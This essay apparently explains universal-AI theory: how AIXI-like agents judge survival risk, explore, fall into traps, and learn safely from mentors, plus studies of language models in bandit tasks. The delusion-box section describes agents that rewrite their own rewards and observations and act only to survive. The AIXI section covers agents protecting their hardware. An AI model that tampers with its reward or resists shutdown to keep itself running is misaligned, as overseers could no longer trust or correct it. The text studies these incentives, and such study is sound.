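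Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it actually takes, approaches zero with probability 1. They compare AIXI's predictions with those of a safe version of the environment, in which it can't die. Every history is at least as probable in the safe version as in the risky one, so the expected total squared difference between the two sets of predictions is no larger in the risky environment than in the safe one, where Solomonoff's bound shows it is finite. AIXI's predictions therefore converge to those of the safe version.

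This limit applies only to histories that never end. With a constant 1 per cent risk at each step, the probability of surviving forever is zero. If an agent has a nonzero chance of surviving forever, the risks along its path must add up to a finite total, so they shrink to zero and AIXI's estimate is right in the end. The estimate is harmful over finite periods. Of 100,000 robots that face a 1 per cent risk at each step, about 657 survive 500 steps. All of them are nearly certain that they are safe, but six or seven will not survive the next step.

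An agent that has survived so far needn't be confident that it would survive actions it hasn't tried. In an example from Martin and colleagues, AIXI never jumps off a cliff, so it keeps believing that jumping might kill it. An agent comes to believe it is immortal only if it takes real risks and survives them.

### Whether survival is evidence

The robot may be able to count its survival as evidence even though it could never have observed anything else. Philosophers discuss this with a story by John Leslie, in which fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and he finds himself unhurt. Either they all missed by accident or they meant to miss. If each marksman misses by accident one time in a hundred, independently of the others, the probability that all fifty do so is $10^{-100}$. Even if the prisoner had thought the probability of a plot to spare him was one in a million, he should now be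 convinced that there was one.

Elliott Sober and other philosophers object to this kind of reasoning. They argue that, given that the prisoner is observing anything, he is certain to be alive whether or not the marksmen meant to miss. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the probability of a plot stays at one in a million. By the same argument, our robot can learn nothing about its risk from its 500 steps.

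The physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a wide-meshed fishing net illustrates the objection well. Every fish in the net is large, but small fish would have slipped through, so the catch is no evidence that the water contains only large ones.

However, the net brings up large fish in either case, whereas the prisoner survives to observe anything only if the marksmen miss. Before the shots, he could have predicted that if they aimed at him, he would almost certainly observe nothing afterwards. "I see that I am alive" therefore had very different probabilities under the two hypotheses, and conditioning on his being alive to look discards this difference.

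A spectator who chose this execution in advance would have seen the result either way, so for her the Bayes factor is $10^{100}$. If she and the prisoner started with the same opinions and talked afterwards, the objection implies that their odds on a plot would differ by that factor, which is hard to accept because they would know all the same facts. A journalist who interviewed only survivors, picked from an enormous number of executions, would be in a different position. Her interviews would be like Eddington's catch, because she would have found a survivor to interview whether or not there was a plot.

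Much of this dispute comes from cosmology. Many physicists believe that life would be impossible if certain constants of nature had slightly different values, and some philosophers take the actual values as evidence for a designer or for many universes. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (2025) argues that these values need an explanation and responds to several objections, including the one from observation bias.

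The bias objection is harder to dismiss for fine-tuning than in the prisoner's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* explains that we have always known the universe permits life, so our probability for this is 1. Bradley Monton has pointed out that to call it improbable, we must set aside some of what we know, including that life exists. It isn't obvious how much else to set aside. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, argue that even the phrase "our presence as observers" has no unique meaning within the theories physicists apply it to.

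The prisoner and the robot don't have this problem, because both held beliefs before the danger began. I think AIXI's update is correct because it fixes the weights of Risky and Safe before its first step, so it doesn't have to work out what it would have believed if it had never existed. If equal numbers of robots start in risky and safe places, 99.3 per cent of those that survive 500 steps are in safe ones.

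The robots that survive in risky places are still wrong about the danger, and they can never learn this from their own survival. But they might find the wreckage of another robot, and a single wreck would refute the hypothesis that nothing in the valley can destroy a robot. It would not refute the hypothesis that everything except this robot is at risk, but a program needs extra bits to make that exception, so that hypothesis would usually start with a lower weight.

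### What it costs to specify the observer's location

A theory can describe the whole world correctly and still fail to predict what an observer will see, because it doesn't specify where the observer is. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) gives an extreme example. Writing all the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), produces a string that contains every finite sequence of digits, including a complete digital film of our universe, if such a film would be finite. This string doesn't help our robot predict the sky, although it seems to be an excellent theory of everything because a very short program can print it. The robot's thousand mornings occur in the string infinitely often, followed by every possible next morning.

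Hutter therefore requires a complete theory to consist of two programs. The program $q$ generates the universe, and the program $s$ extracts one observer's percepts from it. To do so, $s$ has to specify where the camera is, which way it points and what it can detect. Among the pairs that reproduce every observation so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length:

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

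For the string of whole numbers, $q$ is tiny but $s$ is huge, because the only way to find a particular record in the string is to write out that record in full. The total is no shorter than the raw data.

Ordinary astronomy needs far fewer bits to locate an observer. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes another 33, for a total of about 111 bits. He guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, although the shortest one might be a tenth of that. Moving us from the centre of the universe to an arbitrary planet therefore added very little to the length of astronomers' theory.

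The same calculation can give the robot a reason to believe in places it has never seen. Suppose the shortest program for a world that consists only of its valley takes 5,000 bits. A simpler law takes 4,950 bits but generates 1,024 different valleys, so specifying the robot's valley takes 10 more. The description of the larger world is then 40 bits shorter. If the law generated $2^{60}$ valleys, specifying the right one would take 60 bits, and the description of the single valley would be 10 bits shorter.

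This doesn't show whether the robot's valley is typical. A location's weight depends on the length of its description, not on how many other places resemble it, and "the highest valley" may well be shorter than an ordinary valley's number. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, an observer should instead reason as if it had been picked at random from all observers. With one observer per valley and descriptions of equal length, the two approaches agree, because each 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. They disagree when an unusual place is easy to describe. If an observer would receive the same percepts in the unusual place as in an ordinary one, its history can't settle the disagreement.

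### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Some theories imply that an observer's records are worthless. Hutter's paper mentions the Boltzmann brain, a brain like ours that forms by chance, complete with false memories. In a large enough random universe, this will sometimes happen.

A physicist's measurements might lead her to a theory that implies that brains formed by chance with exactly her memories far outnumber people who really made the measurements. If she reasons as a random member of the group containing both, she should conclude that she is almost certainly a chance-formed brain and never measured anything. But the measurements were her reason for believing the theory. Physicists call such a theory cognitively unstable, because nobody can accept it and also rely on the evidence for it.

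This argument shows only that the physicist can't support the theory with records that the theory itself makes worthless. The theory could still be true, since the universe could be full of chance-formed brains whether or not anyone can have good evidence of it. The physicist's memories could also still be false, because a brain with false memories could go through the same argument.

A Bayesian can avoid circular reasoning in a simpler case, where a robot's camera records a printed notice stating that robots of its model have a fault that makes them store invented images. Before seeing the notice, the robot gave the fault a probability of 10 per cent. If the camera works, the chance of seeing such a notice, perhaps as a hoax, is one in a thousand. If the robot has the fault, the chance that an invented image would show exactly this notice is one in a million. The image is therefore a thousand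 times more probable if the camera works. Although it seems to be evidence of the fault, it raises the odds against the fault from 9 to 1 to 9,000 to 1.

Hutter's criterion gives a similar result for Boltzmann brains, which form by chance. Locating one with a particular set of memories takes about as many bits as writing out the memories, while locating a person on Earth takes about 111 bits. An agent that gives more weight to locations with shorter programs will therefore assume that it is a person, even if Boltzmann brains outnumber people. An agent that weights all observers equally may conclude that it is a Boltzmann brain. Both agents have the same memories, so their disagreement also comes entirely from the prior.

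### The delusion box

An agent may also be able to alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. If the world outside the box produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent that have explored enough to suspect that they have such a box. They mostly offer arguments and not full proofs.

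| Agent | What it tries to achieve | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal has been reached, as soon as possible | Produces those observations directly |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids using it consistently |

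The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each cycle. Let $P$ be its credence that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than $P$. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent assumes the best about worlds without a box. So it will certainly use the box once

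$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.6, this happens at a credence of about 71 per cent.

For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the robot's goal is an image taken from a summit 40 steps away, and the box can produce that image in one step, the robot should try the box even if it assigns a probability of only one in 500 billion that the box exists.

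The knowledge-seeking agent has no such incentive, because the box can show it only what it has written itself, which rules out no hypotheses about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it might be distracted by a screen of random static, which would eliminate a great many programs while teaching the robot nothing about the valley.

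Despite the name, none of these agents needs to have a false belief. The reinforcement-learning agent knows that it has programmed its reward, and its forecast of maximum reward is correct. It can leave the rest of its observations unchanged, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see. Their histories stop representing the world outside the box because nothing in their goals depends on that world. The prediction-seeking agent gets its best forecasts by blinding itself, so accurate forecasts are not evidence that an agent's observations are faithful.

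The knowledge-seeking agent avoids using a delusion box that it controls, but this does not protect it from a filter that someone else has placed over its sensors.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can get the maximum reward as long as its code is intact, so in their simplified case the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. It can still use unaltered observations to detect threats. The prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to stay intact, but letting that information in means making prediction errors. An agent that aims only to survive may also stop exploring, for much the same reason as AIXI in Orseau's proof.

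### Agents that are part of their environment

Ordinary AIXI can't consider that the environment might change AIXI's own code, because its hypotheses describe an environment that it acts on from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct way to change this. The paper's "joint AIXI" uses one universal mixture to predict the whole history, including its own actions, so its actions also count as evidence about which program is running the world.

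Joint AIXI's actions don't come from any program in its mixture, because choosing them requires a harder computation than any of those programs performs. The usual convergence theorem therefore doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

The main negative result for joint AIXI concerns an environment that copies the agent's actions, returning 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. There is an infinite sequence of actions on which joint AIXI's mixture never settles on a high probability that the next percept will match the action. Ordinary AIXI's mixture does not fail in this way, because the copying environment keeps at least its prior weight whatever the actions are.

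They also prove that if one normalises the joint mixture's predictions, so that they add up to 1 at every step, it learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, even when an adversary chooses the actions. This includes the copying environment. So on the troublesome sequence, the probability that the original mixture keeps withholding from the right digit is missing from its predictions, rather than assigned to the wrong digit. If one reads this missing probability as a chance of death, joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to its imminent death in an environment that can't harm it.

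Joint AIXI might never choose the sequence an adversary would, so nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The positive result covers only environments without randomness, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends further. They think an excellent approach is a version of AIXI that uses the oracles described earlier and can therefore predict its own actions.

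### Whether AIXI could discover that its hardware can break

Neither result settles an older disagreement about ordinary AIXI. Critics worry that if AIXI could be run on a computer, it might drop an anvil on that computer to see what would happen. AIXI can believe that a falling anvil, like a jump off a cliff, will end its rewards. But it can't represent the reason, which is that the anvil would destroy the machine that chooses its actions, because in all of its hypotheses those actions come from outside the environment.

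AIXI's defenders answer that people have long believed in an immaterial soul and have still mostly avoided fatal head injuries. But people learn from minor injuries. Whether AIXI could do the same depends on how it treats past actions that it wouldn't have chosen, which its formula doesn't specify.

Suppose a technician opens the robot's case and presses on a chip, and while he does so, the robot turns right whenever its policy would have chosen left. If the history lists the action the robot actually performed, it contains "right", followed by an unsurprising image of the robot turning right. The policy would have chosen "left", but AIXI learns nothing about the chip from this, because the probabilities of actions cancel when it compares hypotheses.

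Now suppose that the robot ignores the listed actions and works out from its percepts what it would have chosen at each step. Its history then contains "left", followed by an image of the robot turning right. A short program can explain this by swapping left and right while someone presses the chip. AIXI treats the swap as an ordinary fact about its environment, like a fault in the camera cable. If it also knows some physics, it can infer that a heavy blow to the chip would probably scramble its actions permanently, and it will keep anvils away from the chip without believing that its choices come from there.

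This version of AIXI therefore has a good reason to protect its hardware, but only if someone first tampers with the hardware harmlessly and the robot can see its own movements. The argument also assumes that the robot can always work out correctly what it would have chosen, although a real robot would have to do this on the same chip that the technician is pressing.

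## Exploration as a test of representativeness, and its cost

The robot can't recover images that a flood destroyed, but it can drive up to the ridge and look. An agent can fill gaps in coverage itself by taking an action it has never taken and seeing what follows. Orseau proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring in this way. Other agents never stop, and researchers have proved that these agents come to act about as well as possible in every environment they consider. But an agent that keeps testing everything will also test actions from which it can't recover.

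### Agents that keep exploring

Occasional random actions aren't enough. Suppose the robot explores in cycle $t$ with probability $1/t$, and a gate on the ridge is open only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its chances of exploring in those cycles are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. So over an infinite life the robot can expect to try the gate only once while it is open, and there is a 29 per cent chance that it never does. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a robot that explored more often could still miss something rarer.

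Thompson sampling is more systematic. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) adapts it to the kind of environment that AIXI faces. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, giving each a chance equal to its current weight.
2. Work out the best policy for that hypothesis and follow it for one effective horizon.
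3. Update the weights on everything observed, and draw again.

The effective horizon is the number of cycles after which the rest of the future carries only a small share of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of 1 per cent, the horizon is 44 cycles. The agent lowers this share as time passes.

In the two-action example, the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 never tried action B because it gave B only a 10 per cent chance of being good. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs draws "B is good" and chooses B in one period out of ten on average. If B is bad, the sampler finds out at once but must keep choosing B for the rest of the period, so it loses about 26 units of reward instead of 0.6. This commitment is wasteful here, but it can help when a reward lies at the end of a long path. Leike gives an example in which an agent can miss such a reward forever if it doesn't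 keep exploring for an entire effective horizon at a time.

Leike explains why the method works by sorting the hypotheses the agent might draw into three groups. Some lead the agent to a policy that is close to the best. Others predict more reward than the environment can give, and they lose weight when the actual rewards are lower. The rest predict too little reward, and the agent may learn nothing by acting on one of these, because the hypothesis may correctly predict the rewards of the cautious policy it leads to. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent also keeps drawing hypotheses from the first group, and the rewards are then higher than the pessimistic hypotheses predicted.

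This helps even with the dogmatic prior that gave the feared environment a weight of 91 per cent, because a Thompson sampler draws some other hypothesis in about one period out of eleven. Once the agent leaves the river while following one of these other hypotheses and receives a single non-blank image, it can rule out the feared environment.

Such persistence loses a lot of reward when most tests are futile. In another example, adapted from Leike, a machine has 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.995, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. An agent that pulls the first lever for 100 cycles earns half a unit less than the maximum possible. A Thompson sampler searches for the lever that gives 1 and loses about 50 units on average before finding it, even if it drops each lever after a single pull.

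Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and explore all the time. One kind maximises its expected information gain, which is the drop in the entropy of its weights:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{after}}), \qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_i w(i) \log_2 \frac{1}{w(i)}$$

If an information-seeking agent is 90 per cent sure that B is bad, its belief has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Trying B would reduce this to zero and choosing A would leave it unchanged, so the agent tries B at once. An older kind of knowledge-seeking agent prefers percepts that it considers improbable, whatever they reveal. If it can toss a coin that it knows to be fair, it will do so forever, because it counts each toss as 1 bit and trying B as only 0.47. The information-seeking agent expects to learn nothing from the coin. According to Leike, information-seeking agents learn the value even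 of policies they don't follow, which AIXI may never do.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp alternates between exploring and maximising reward. In each cycle, it calculates how much information it could expect to gain by only exploring over the next effective horizon. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold, it explores for that whole period. Otherwise, it takes the single action that maximises expected reward, then starts the next cycle. The threshold falls towards zero, but exploration still becomes rarer because a prior with finite entropy limits the total information the agent can expect to gain. For example, an agent that starts with 100 bits of entropy can't expect more than 1,000 exploration periods with an expected gain of over 0.1 bits each. A related agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain.

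Optimistic agents act on the most promising hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out. In the two-action example, such an agent tries B in the first cycle, no matter how little weight it gives to the hypothesis that B is good. It then either gets the predicted reward or rules out that hypothesis.

### Three kinds of convergence

Asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the value of an agent's policy and the best value still achievable to approach zero. This convergence can be defined in more than one way.

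| Agent | What approaches zero | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | The expected shortfall (optimality in mean) | The list of environments is countable and includes the true one |
| BayesExp | The average shortfall over all cycles so far, with probability 1 (weak optimality) | The same, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | The shortfall itself, with probability 1 (strong optimality) | Geometric or similar discounting, and a prior with finite entropy |
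| Optimistic agents | The average shortfall over all cycles so far, with probability 1 (weak optimality) | A much more restricted class of environments |

An example from Leike shows how strong optimality can fail while optimality in mean holds. The robot earns half a unit per cycle by the river. As far as it knows, a gate up the path may open permanently in some cycle, but the gate never does. Hypotheses that the gate has just opened keep their weight until the robot goes to look, and there are always more of them, so a robot using Thompson sampling sets out infinitely often. On each trip, it keeps walking when a robot that knew the gate never opens would turn back. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall at that moment is at least 0.045, so the shortfall does not converge to zero. But the trips become less frequent, and the *expected* shortfall does approach zero.

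Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal. Leike proved only that it is optimal in mean and left open whether it is also weakly optimal.

### Small versions in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran simplified versions of such agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle the agent spends there. The agent loses 1 point for crossing an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so it can't recognise the reward tile until it receives a reward there. In the simplest set-up, it knows the layout but not which tile gives the reward, so it has 100 hypotheses. The scores are averages over 50 runs.

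A Bayesian agent that plans like AIXI but uses this short list had effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. In a larger maze of 20 by 20 tiles, such an agent explored widely, then settled on a low-reward tile without finding the better one.

Thompson sampling, which has the stronger guarantee, did worse than the Bayesian agent. Whenever it drew a hypothesis, it went to one tile and waited there, which is a slow way to search a maze. The planner also looked only six steps ahead, so the agent couldn't do anything useful if the chosen tile was farther away. In Aslanides's longer report on the software, none of 50 Thompson sampling runs found the rewarding tile in the first 50 cycles. Thompson sampling still did better than Q-learning with random exploration. The gap to the Bayesian agent narrowed when both could plan ten steps ahead and had a tenth of a second to choose each action,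 since Thompson sampling needs less computation.

The knowledge-seeking agents that preferred improbable percepts got stuck at a source of random noise. The information-seeking agent had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by cycle 440. It found the reward tile early on but ignored it.

It is less clear whether the extra exploration helped. In a second set-up, the agent treats the contents of each tile as a separate unknown, so it learns nothing about the other tiles when it finds one that gives reward, and it keeps looking. Aslanides and colleagues write that the Bayesian agent performed significantly better in this set-up, but Aslanides writes in the longer report that its average reward was worse.

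These results are consistent with the theorems, which concern an infinite future. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, the effective horizon at the 1 per cent level is 459 cycles, so a planner that looks six steps ahead can't carry out the long expeditions the proofs rely on. The experiments show that an agent with a guarantee about its behaviour in the limit can perform badly for as long as anyone is likely to run it. They can't show how harmful exploration would be in a dangerous environment, because the maze contained no hazards worse than walls.

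### Two environments and no safe test

Suppose the robot's first action is to turn left or right, and that it considers only two environments:

| First move | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Reward of 1 in every cycle forever | Reward of 0 in every cycle forever |
| Right | Reward of 0 in every cycle forever | Reward of 1 in every cycle forever |

Researchers measure the damage by regret, the total reward that a policy $\pi$ forgoes over $m$ cycles compared with the best policy from the very beginning:

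$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbf{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big]$$

An agent learns successfully in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than $m$, so that the loss per cycle approaches zero. If the robot turns left with probability $q$, its expected regret is $(1-q)m$ in the first environment and $qm$ in the second. For any $q$, at least one of these is $m/2$ or more. The robot can't make a small trial first, because the two environments differ only in what happens after it has turned.

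Yet the robot satisfies asymptotic optimality either way. After the wrong turn every action is worth 0, so whatever it does is the best available. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and criticise asymptotic optimality for counting an agent in hell as a success. The criticism is fair if the standard is meant to measure how well the agent's life went, but the standard still makes sense as a measure of whether the agent has learned its present situation.

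Leike connects the two standards through an assumption called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi} \Big|\, \mathbf{E}^{\pi^*}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_t)\big] - \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_{\mu}(h_t)\big] \Big| \to 0$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ is the best value still achievable after the history $h_t$. The first term assumes that the agent has acted perfectly so far, and the second assumes that it has followed any other policy $\pi$, however bad. The formula requires the difference between them to vanish over time. If it does, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time, so Thompson sampling learns successfully in such environments. The theorem also requires that every cycle carry some weight, that later cycles never carry more than earlier ones, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly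 than time.

An environment can be unrecoverable even if it contains no trap. Suppose the river gives a reward of 1 per cycle, and a robot can always get back to it from its worst mistake in ten unrewarded cycles. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's discounted future reward at the start of the return trip is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of that of a robot that never left. The loss is as large in cycle one million as in cycle one, so the environment isn't recoverable. With a discount factor of 0.999, the loss would be only about 1%. Leike therefore recommends discount functions that make the agent gradually more patient.

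### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, but Cohen and colleagues proved that it is still dangerous. They assume that the agent has to succeed in every computable environment, and that the true environment satisfies a condition they call No Heaven. Under this condition, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than 1, the maximum. Rewards may still reach the maximum infinitely often, provided they don't stay near it for most of an effective horizon.

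Their theorem concerns any event $E$ that an agent might cause. The event is accessible infinitely often if four things exist:

- a computable policy that can bring it about,
- a recognisable type of situation that keeps recurring,
- a fixed number of steps $k$, and
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ above zero, such that following the policy for $k$ steps from that situation causes $E$ with more than that probability.

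If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 either $E$ happens or $E$ is accessible only finitely many times. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, the same guarantee requires that $E$ be accessible in a lasting share of all cycles.

The main step in the proof shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose the robot often finds itself at the edge of a cliff but drives over it only finitely many times, say three. It survives because a ledge usually catches it. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the fourth drive, then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the robot's history is the same in both. In the second environment, the robot could reach a value of 1 by driving over the edge once more. It never does, and by the No Heaven condition its value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish. So it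 isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any number in place of three, and for any computable sequence of actions. Orseau's proof about AIXI relied on a similar environment.

If each drive over the edge has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving a thousand drives is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. This chance approaches zero as the number of drives grows.

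Cohen and colleagues add that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing something. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have jumped if it had regular access to a high roof.

"Incapacitated" in the paper's title refers to the other possibility, that the agent loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world can lose this ability only by losing most of its others. That is plausible for a robot trapped at the bottom of a pit, but a robot whose owner has fenced off every cliff would also count as incapacitated, and it might be doing very well. The theorem also puts no limit on how long an agent could earn good rewards before it is destroyed or incapacitated. Dropping the No Heaven assumption weakens the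 result less than it seems to, because Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without it.

A Bayesian agent avoids this fate because it eventually stops exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to that cycle never coming, and most of the remaining probability to early cycles. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action in the first cycle raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a trial in cycle 100 has failed, another would be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop, given their theorem.

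### What the ways out take on trust

An agent that can't safely test an action needs some other source of information about it. The oldest solution is to assume that there are no traps, either because every state is reachable from every other or because someone regularly puts the agent back at the start. This is sensible for a program that plays video games. A robot can't confirm the assumption from having recovered from every mistake so far, because there may be traps it hasn't entered. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption to childhood, when parents make sure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. The child can explore safely because the parents already know where the dangers are.

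Their own agent, Mentee, uses such a person as its mentor and never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor, it is likely to hand over control. Whenever it keeps control, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. They prove that the probability of handing over approaches zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 maze in which each tile had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 per cycle forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random among the other tiles. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, while handing control to the mentor in 6.7 per cent of cycles. The other learning agents explored until they fell into a trap.

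Mentee relies on its mentor not to do anything disastrous, and its lists must include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Even then, the proof covers only Mentee's exploration. Mentee might still fall into a trap while pursuing reward if it has generalised badly from its observations.

Plaut and colleagues go further and bound the agent's regret. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes his own choices, so losses from falling into a trap count as regret. The agent records the situations in which it asked for help and what the mentor did. It takes an action only if the mentor took that action in a similar recorded situation, and otherwise it asks for help. Its average regret per cycle and the share of cycles in which it asks both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states. Earlier guarantees of this kind with a mentor required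 a finite number of states.

The result depends on local generalisation, the premise that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is about as safe in a similar one. The agent needs a reliable measure of similarity, and the upper bound on how often it asks the mentor rises steeply with the number of features $n$ that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is a share $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ of $T$ cycles. Over a million cycles this is 10 per cent with two features but 53 per cent with ten, and reducing it to 10 per cent with ten features would take $10^{22}$ cycles. The setting is also narrower than Hutter's, because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

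When no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act, as in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025). In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a description of a patient, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or follows a policy it already has. Following the policy earns at most 1, but there is no limit on how much it can lose. The policy works well on one familiar type of input, and its expected reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

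They first show that an agent which acts in the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Optimism fails here because no later success makes up for the loss. But caution also has limits, as in Heaven or Hell. Suppose that $L$ is 1 and that all inputs in a thousand rounds lie at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. If the agent acts once, it may lose 999, and if it never acts, it may forgo 1,000 in total.

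Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore draws a boundary around the familiar input, at a distance of $\ln T$ for $T$ rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds. The agent always abstains outside this boundary. The algorithm divides the region inside into small cells, and the agent acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm. The agent's average regret approaches zero if abstaining is safe, the agent knows $L$, and the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

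This agent can expect to lose little through caution only if it assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as past ones. Universal induction didn't need that assumption. If the inputs gradually drift away from the familiar one, the agent avoids harm by doing nothing, but it forgoes whatever it could have earned by acting. It also can't learn how acting on the distant inputs turns out while it abstains from them.

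## How present AI systems misjudge what their data show

Liaw and Plaut's agent leaves some actions untried because its designers made it cautious. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also leave many actions untried, although nobody designed them to. Developers train these models to predict text, and many then train them further with rewards. A model working as an agent learns about a new task by reading its history, a text that lists its past actions and their results.

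### Options that language models never try

Researchers test exploration with bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs. Work from 2024 had found that language models explore unreliably in such tasks. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how many options the models leave untried. They gave 64 tasks of 50 steps each to Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten options, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of them on average, and the other two tried 65 per cent. With 20 options, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent. Coverage hardly grew after the first ten steps, because the models kept returning to the best option they had found.

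The models fail here to cover all the options, though leaving some untried isn't always a mistake. Trying each of 20 options once takes 40 per cent of a 50-step task, and in those tasks the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, the standard algorithm used as the benchmark. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon.

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The algorithm chooses the option $a$ with the highest score

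$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the option's average reward so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, $t$ is the number of steps so far and $C$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried options. It grows with $t$, so a neglected option eventually gets another chance.

Schmied and colleagues also found a failure that the short horizon doesn't explain. They asked the largest model to calculate these scores and then act on them. It identified the right option in 87 per cent of its calculations. But when the calculation was right, it chose that option only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried. The same model performed almost as well as UCB when the researchers had every option tried once at the start, so it could use a complete set of data that it had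 failed to collect itself.

Training with rewards raised the smallest model's coverage by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for each untried option raised it further, from 50 to 70 per cent. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins* that training can improve a model's average score and still make it more likely to give up on the best option. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on tasks with five options. Over 300 steps, its average reward rose from 0.79 to between 1.01 and 1.05, depending on the training method, about the same as UCB's 1.04. The trained versions ignored the best option for the whole second half of a task in three to six runs out of 64, and UCB did so in three. The untrained model never did. These counts are too small to rank the training methods.

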